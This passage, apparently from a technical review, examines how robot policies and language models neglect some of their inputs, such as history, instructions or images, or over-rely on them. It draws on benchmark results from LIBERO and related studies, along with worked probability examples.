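One policy type had a ratio above 1 and the other below, probably because they produce actions differently. A regression policy tends towards an average of the plausible actions, which makes its movements smooth, while a diffusion policy draws one of them at random and may choose differently each time it plans. Data and history length cannot explain the difference, because both types had the same tasks and received 16 steps of history.

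Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, tested whether diffusion policies fail with long histories. They trained almost 200 policies in simulation, varying the task, network design, amount of data and history length (up to 80 steps), and found no general collapse. The denoising transformer that Torne and colleagues had used failed badly in many cases, but a convolutional network that could attend to each past frame separately did much better.

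The amount of data also mattered. With 50 demonstrations of Square, success fell as the history grew, but with 200 the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Simple grasping tasks needed even less data to avoid a clear drop. Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once, so individual comparisons may be unreliable, although the pattern recurs across tasks.

They also question what past-token prediction contributed. The original diffusion policy already predicted past actions, as did every policy in their main comparison. Predicting past actions gave no consistent benefit on its own. It seemed to work better when they trained the image encoder on short histories and then froze it. Torne and colleagues had also done this, but only to save time and memory.

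One task measured the use of history more directly than the predictability ratio does. A robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. With little data, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly, but when they succeeded, they usually returned it to the correct side. Failure to use the past was therefore not their main problem.

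On Square with 50 demonstrations, Agarwal and colleagues also found that longer histories lowered a second convolutional design's error on held-out demonstrations but reduced its success rate. They attribute this to overfitting and to the policy's own errors leading it into unfamiliar situations. They improved results by randomly varying the history length during training, a method similar to history dropout. With little data, the resulting long-history policies matched the best short-history ones.

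Policies also differ in how many future actions they predict at a time. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to enter a password on a set of buttons, which requires remembering how many they have already pressed. They tested how accurately they could read that number from the policy's internal features. The errors were 7.2 times as large on the policy's own runs as on expert recordings when it had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times as large when it had learned to predict 50. Predicting more actions at a time also greatly improved the success rate. This resembles the effect of wider frame spacing in Tacotron, because repeating the last action is a good prediction for the next moment but a poor one for a second later. The policies of Wen and colleagues predicted one action at a time, which rewards copying the most.

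Sobol Mark and colleagues think the deeper problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert recordings contain few of the histories that an imperfect robot will produce. When they trained the network to report the number of pressed buttons, its counts on expert recordings became more accurate, but its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Their method shows the policy only a few key moments from the past, which another AI model selects. On four real-robot tasks it succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 32% for past-token prediction and 13% for a policy simply given a long history. In one of these tasks, the simple long-history policy caught up once it had enough demonstrations.

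These newer policies also still copy in a way that the predictability test would miss. One real-robot task was to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. A policy with a long history sometimes closed its gripper on nothing, carried the empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, or tried again after a successful grasp. It was replaying the recorded routine whatever the camera showed. Because the routine came from the expert, the policy's actions could be as predictable as the expert's, giving a ratio of 1. A substitution test could detect the fault by keeping the earlier frames, replacing the current image of a full gripper with one of an empty gripper, and checking whether the robot still heads for the bowl.

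## Agents that combine several input streams

A household robot may receive camera images and a written instruction. A software agent may receive a request, screenshots and tool results, along with everything it has written so far. An agent with several conditioning inputs can follow one external stream and neglect another, as when a robot does the job the scene suggests instead of the one in its instruction. It can also rely on its own past and neglect all the external streams, as when an assistant keeps to an early guess regardless of what its tools return.

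For an external stream $X_i$, the information gain is now

$$I(Y_t; X_i \mid X_{-i}, Y_{<t})$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other external streams and $Y_{<t}$ for the agent's own past output. Either of these can make the gain small, but the remedies differ. Deleting the agent's past does nothing for a robot that ignores its instruction because the picture already suggests a task.

### A stream that the network learns too slowly

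Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied classifiers with two input streams. Each stream had its own branch of the network, and the branches exchanged information at several layers. To find out how much a branch depended on the other stream, they replaced what it received from there with the average over the training data. The *conditional utilisation rate* is the resulting relative loss of accuracy:

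$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

Here $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the branch for stream $m_0$ when it also receives information from $m_1$, and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy without that information. If accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, the rate is 0.625.

One of Wu and colleagues' networks recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth video. The rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth, so the network relied almost entirely on the depth video. They propose the *greedy learner hypothesis*, that a network comes to rely on whichever stream it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the other. This closely resembles gradient starvation, but the competing input is a second external stream instead of the network's history.

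However, colour may add nothing to what the depth video already shows, so a rate of 0.01 does not prove a fault. A better sign of failed learning is an earlier result the paper cites, in which networks trained on images and sound recognised human actions less accurately than networks trained on images alone. Redundancy cannot explain the lower accuracy, because a network that ignored the sound would have done as well as the image-only one.

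The rate requires a finished model and a test set, so Wu and colleagues also measure learning speed during training. They compare the size of the updates to the parameters for each stream, and when the model learns faster from one stream, they steer training towards the other. This improved results on new data in three datasets, including the gestures, which supports their view that unequal speed is part of the cause. *MILES* (2025) balances the learning speeds using a simpler version of the rate, which compares performance with both streams to performance with one.

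### Dropping whole streams during training

*Stream dropout* deletes an entire input stream from some training examples. It works like history dropout, except that there are several streams to choose from, and deleting the wrong one makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot has two equally common tasks. The instruction always specifies the correct task, which can also be inferred from the scene with 95% accuracy.

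| Training inputs | Average gain of the instruction, bits per episode |
|---|---|
| Image and instruction always present | 0.29 |
| Image missing half the time | 0.64 |
| Instruction missing half the time | 0.14 |

Deleting the image during training makes the instruction more useful to the network, while deleting the instruction halves its usefulness and further trains the network to infer the task from the scene.

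An experiment by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, agrees with this calculation. They trained a version of the robot model π0.5 with randomly missing instructions, to prepare it for classifier-free guidance. They then tested this version with guidance, and the ordinary model without it, on unfamiliar tasks in familiar scenes. The robot touched the object named in the instruction in 9.5% of trials with the guided version, compared with 39.3% with the ordinary model.

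Deleting the image is harder, because a robot must see an object to grasp it. *LA4VLA* (2026) proposes pretraining on instructions and movements without images, so that the model first learns how words relate to movements. A test with opposite instructions motivated this proposal. The instructions produced clearly different movements with the usual image, but when another image from the same scene replaced it, a score for how well the end points separated fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The model had apparently learned the instructions only in combination with particular images.

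### Robots that succeed without an instruction

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It usually chooses each movement from the current image and the instruction, with no record of its past output, so when it fails to follow the instruction, this is mainly because it relies too heavily on the image. The image still carries some information about past movements, because it shows the current position of the robot's arm.

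Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a named object in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. The scene alone can therefore reveal the task. Fang and colleagues measured success with and without the instruction on the benchmark's four suites:

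| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Present | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

All three models do badly on the Goal suite without an instruction, because its tasks share one scene and the image doesn't show which one to perform. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without an instruction as with one.

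The table shows that a high LIBERO score is poor evidence of instruction following. Success without an instruction is not in itself condition neglect, because a good model may well infer the task when the scene makes it obvious. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. A model trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% for a model with instructions, a difference of about three percentage points.

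The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that with an empty instruction on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials, π0.5 in 31.6% and a smaller model, SmolVLA, in none. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0.5 averaged 46.9% over the four suites and π0 26.3%. SmolVLA's failure without an instruction does not prove that it understands instructions. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, and a model that had only memorised which routine goes with each sentence would also fail without the sentence.

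Tests with reworded instructions fit the label theory for some models. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks, one at a time. Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success, 25.3 points, and they conclude that the models largely ignore language. That is plausible for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. But the older OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, and rewording would not affect a model that ignored its instruction.

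Zhou and colleagues also give mixed evidence on rewording, describing the models as severely sensitive to it in one place and as stable, because of overfitting, in another. In their clearest example, which is qualitative, the robot made nearly the same movement after they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters.

The same robot reached for the salad dressing even after the bottle had been removed, and closed its gripper on air. The model seems to use the picture to recognise a familiar scene and then replay a movement, without checking the words or the details of the picture. Favouring vision over language is therefore only part of the explanation. The model does need some visual input, since success fell nearly to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras.

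Later results on LIBERO-Plus are higher. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total of 84.6% for π0.5, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. But the total covers changes such as lighting and camera position, and π0.5 does poorly when the instruction asks for something new.

### Asking for a different task in the same scene

Giving a model a new instruction in a familiar scene is a much stronger test than giving it a blank instruction, because the two input streams then call for different actions. Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to pick up alphabet soup, and made similar swaps elsewhere. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

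Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF, and counted both kinds of outcome:

| Model | Touched the object named in the instruction | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column matters most because a lack of skill could explain why a robot fails at a new task, but not why it competently does something else instead.

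Lack of skill still explains some of the failures. On one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the old task and kept the new instruction. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The old object had evidently been drawing the robot away, but most attempts failed even without it.

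A low success rate can also make a model look more responsive than it is. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tested eight models in situations that contradicted the premise of the task. All of them completed the original task less often, as they would if they had noticed the conflict, but they often still approached the original target. Even in failed runs, the early part of the movement resembled that of a normal successful run, with an average similarity above 0.65 for every model.

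Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's effect with a form of classifier-free guidance in which a second model, trained on images alone, provides the prediction without the instruction. For π0.5, success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7% and completion of the old tasks fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot still did the old task more often than the new one.

They also tested a physical robot arm in the laboratory. In each scene, they gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task and none, one or two of each alternative, such as taking the left-hand cup instead of the middle one. The totals below combine ten trials on each of four alternatives.

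| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes, π0.5 | Successes, π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone did, which suggests that missing data is the larger problem. But guidance helped in every row without adding data, so the model must have learned some response to the instruction that was too weak to override the image. These trials used a physical robot but were small. The other robot results come from simulated benchmarks, and no results here come from robots in everyday use.

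### Corrections that work no better than their opposites

An instruction can also say how to do a task, for example which end of a carrot to grasp. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether robot models use such advice. They collected failed attempts at simulated pick-and-place tasks and had another AI model watch each failure and write a correction of one or two sentences. They checked a sample of 50 corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong.

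They then reran each failure in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the old seed and the correction, and with the old seed and an inverted correction ("left" in place of "right"). The table gives the share of failures that each method turned into successes.

| Models | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
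| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Only the retry got fresh random numbers, so the comparison with it, though it looks damning, is not quite fair. The two corrections are easier to compare with each other. For the general models, good advice worked about as well as the opposite advice. The added words changed the movement without steering it. If the models had ignored the words entirely, they would mostly have repeated the same failure.

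Attention measurements by Park and colleagues give little support to the idea that weak attention alone explains why the models make so little use of corrections. The ratio of attention on the correction to attention on the task instruction ranged from 0.41 to 1.03 across models, but corrections did not clearly beat inverted corrections in any of them, including those with the higher ratios. However, attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences an output.

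Park and colleagues favor an explanation based on the data. In a standard robot dataset, a single instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", accompanies every moment of a demonstration. The instruction stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps, lifts and lowers, so it identifies the task but cannot help predict which of these actions comes next. The wording is also repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training sets for these models in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

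To test this, they kept the demonstrations and changed only the sentences. They divided each of 43,771 recordings into about six segments and added a description of the movement in each segment. Then they trained all five models on the new sentences and trained control versions on the old ones for just as long.

The retrained models moved the robot further in the requested direction under a correction than under its inverse in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for the controls and 50% by chance. This is the best causal evidence in this group of studies, because both sets of models had the same robot movements in their training data, the same network designs and the same amount of training. The result counts against a purely architectural explanation, and against the idea that the models cannot encode such sentences. The timing and content of the new sentences changed together, so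 the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The effect on success was smaller. Corrections now rescued 12.1% of failures, compared with 5.9% for the controls, but inverted corrections rescued 9.6% and plain retries 14.4%. A robot can move left when told to and still fail because the gripper then closes too early.

The new skill was also narrow. Park and colleagues built three tasks in which a requirement appeared only in the instruction. In one, the robot had to grasp a named end of a carrot. Of the retrained models' successful grasps, 35.3% were at the correct end, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another, the robot had to go around a transparent barrier it could not see, but every successful run passed over the barrier instead. The added sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so the models learned to follow roughly the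 kinds of words that the new data tied to movements.

The instructions are a sentence or two, so limits on long inputs are an unlikely cause here. The instructions may still have little influence because, as Fang and colleagues note, the input typically contains a few dozen pieces of text alongside hundreds or thousands of pieces of image.

### When an agent's own text is the strongest input

Systems that answer questions about pictures can fail in a way that looks similar. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier findings that such systems ignored the picture and guessed from the wording of the question. The competing input in those systems is text that someone else wrote, whereas in an agent that writes at length it may be the agent's own earlier text.

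Suppose a model is describing a photograph. Its first words depend heavily on the image. After it has written about a kitchen, a table and two plates, "chair" is a good guess from the text alone, so the model may mention a chair even if the photograph contains none.

The image's influence should fall somewhat as the text grows, as with the source of a translation, so a decline alone doesn't show that the model is neglecting the image. A substitution test at one word is more informative. The test keeps the text up to "next to the table is a", removes the photograph, and compares the probability of "chair" with and without it. If the probability is 60% with the photograph and 62% without, and the photograph plainly shows no chair, the model is relying on its own text.

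An early wrong answer can also persist because a stated answer is usually evidence that the answer is true. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, A and B, and authors who state an answer are right nine times out of ten. An agent states A, and a tool then returns a result that is 20 times as likely if B is true. A reader who trusts the agent as much as any other author now has odds of 20 to 9 in favour of B, a probability of 69%. But if the agent only guessed A, its guess is not evidence, and the odds should be 20 to 1, or 95%.

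Repetition makes this worse. If the agent has stated A three times and treats each statement as separate evidence, the odds become 729 to 20 in favour of A, and the tool result barely changes its belief. The driving policy that takes its own braking as a sign of a pedestrian makes the same mistake. The agent makes this mistake only if it treats its own text like text from an informed author, and training on conversations where the assistant corrects itself could discourage that.

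Mistakes in a model's history can also lead to more mistakes, even on separate questions. For example, if one in ten authors of the training text is careless and makes an error in 20% of steps, while the others make errors in 1%, a model that has learned to imitate this text starts with an error rate of 2.9%. After one error, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and a faithful imitation includes an error in 14% of steps. After two errors in a row, the figure is almost 20%. The model's error rate rises because the earlier errors make a careless author more likely, while its ability stays the same.

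These calculations show how the effect could arise but don't measure its size in any current assistant. Measuring it requires care because errors also cluster when problems are hard or when a model loses track of details in a long input, whoever wrote that input. A fair test would ask the same next question after two versions of one conversation, equal in length, one with the agent's earlier mistakes and one with those mistakes corrected. A third version, with neutral text in place of the earlier answers, would show how much length alone matters.

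Wang and Sennrich's experiment with unrelated translation prefixes came close to this design. But a random sentence is a less subtle error than a plausible mistake, and a translation model has no tools or later messages that could correct the error.

### A model that waits for a silent helper

Relying too much on an external stream can be just as harmful as neglecting it. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, connected two small language models so that they run side by side. The main model writes the answer, and the helper can operate a calculator. They exchange no text. At each step, a trained connection mixes some of the helper's internal state into that of the main model:

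$$h_p \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_p + \sigma f(h_a)$$

$h_p$ and $h_a$ are the internal states of the main model and the helper, and $f$ translates one into the terms of the other. The gate $\sigma$ ranges from 0, where the helper has no effect, to 1, where the main model's state is replaced entirely. Adding the connection raised accuracy on arithmetic from 36.2% to 96.5%. A version with the same connection that bypassed the helper reached only 48.0%, so the main model was using the calculator.

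The two models learned to work together in stages. In a run on multiplication alone, information began to flow to the helper almost immediately, and the helper then learned to call the calculator with the right numbers. But accuracy stayed at zero for 28,000 training examples before it jumped to between 40% and 60% within the next 4,000 to 8,000. In a test just before the jump, the helper would have looked useless. A stream that appears to be ignored may need more training, particularly when several parts must all work before accuracy improves.

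Flamant and colleagues point out that the main model will never learn to use the calculator's result if the answer appears in the training text before that result could have arrived. They therefore schedule each calculation to finish before the answer is due. If there isn't enough room, they insert spaces into the main model's text to delay the answer.

In this training data, the helper always replies. When the helper failed to make a calculation in use, the main model wrote spaces indefinitely. Flamant and colleagues explain that the model had never been trained on cases where an expected signal was missing. The inserted spaces may also have contributed, although the paper does not test this. In training, a run of spaces ends when the result arrives, so without a result, each new space could lead the model to write another. If so, the fault starts with the missing external signal and continues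 because the model relies on its own history.

The remedy was to drop the helper's contribution from a few training examples while still requiring an answer from the main model, which learned to carry on with its best estimate. Only 0.4% of the helper's calculations were dropped. Higher rates made the helper worse, and lower rates gave too little protection.

The 0.4% rate is far below the 50% to 95% that animation and pitch models needed, probably because the helper's signal should stay reliable and the main model needs only some examples of silence. This rate provides about 400 such examples in every 100,000 calculations and leaves the signal's value almost unchanged.

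The connection also lowered accuracy when the main model needed little help. On a standard set of school word problems, the main model alone solved 49.6%, more than any of the 890 connected versions. The version with the best arithmetic score solved 39.1%. Flamant and colleagues suspect that the helper's signal disrupts reasoning that the main model already does well, and that a calculator adds little when the arithmetic is easy.
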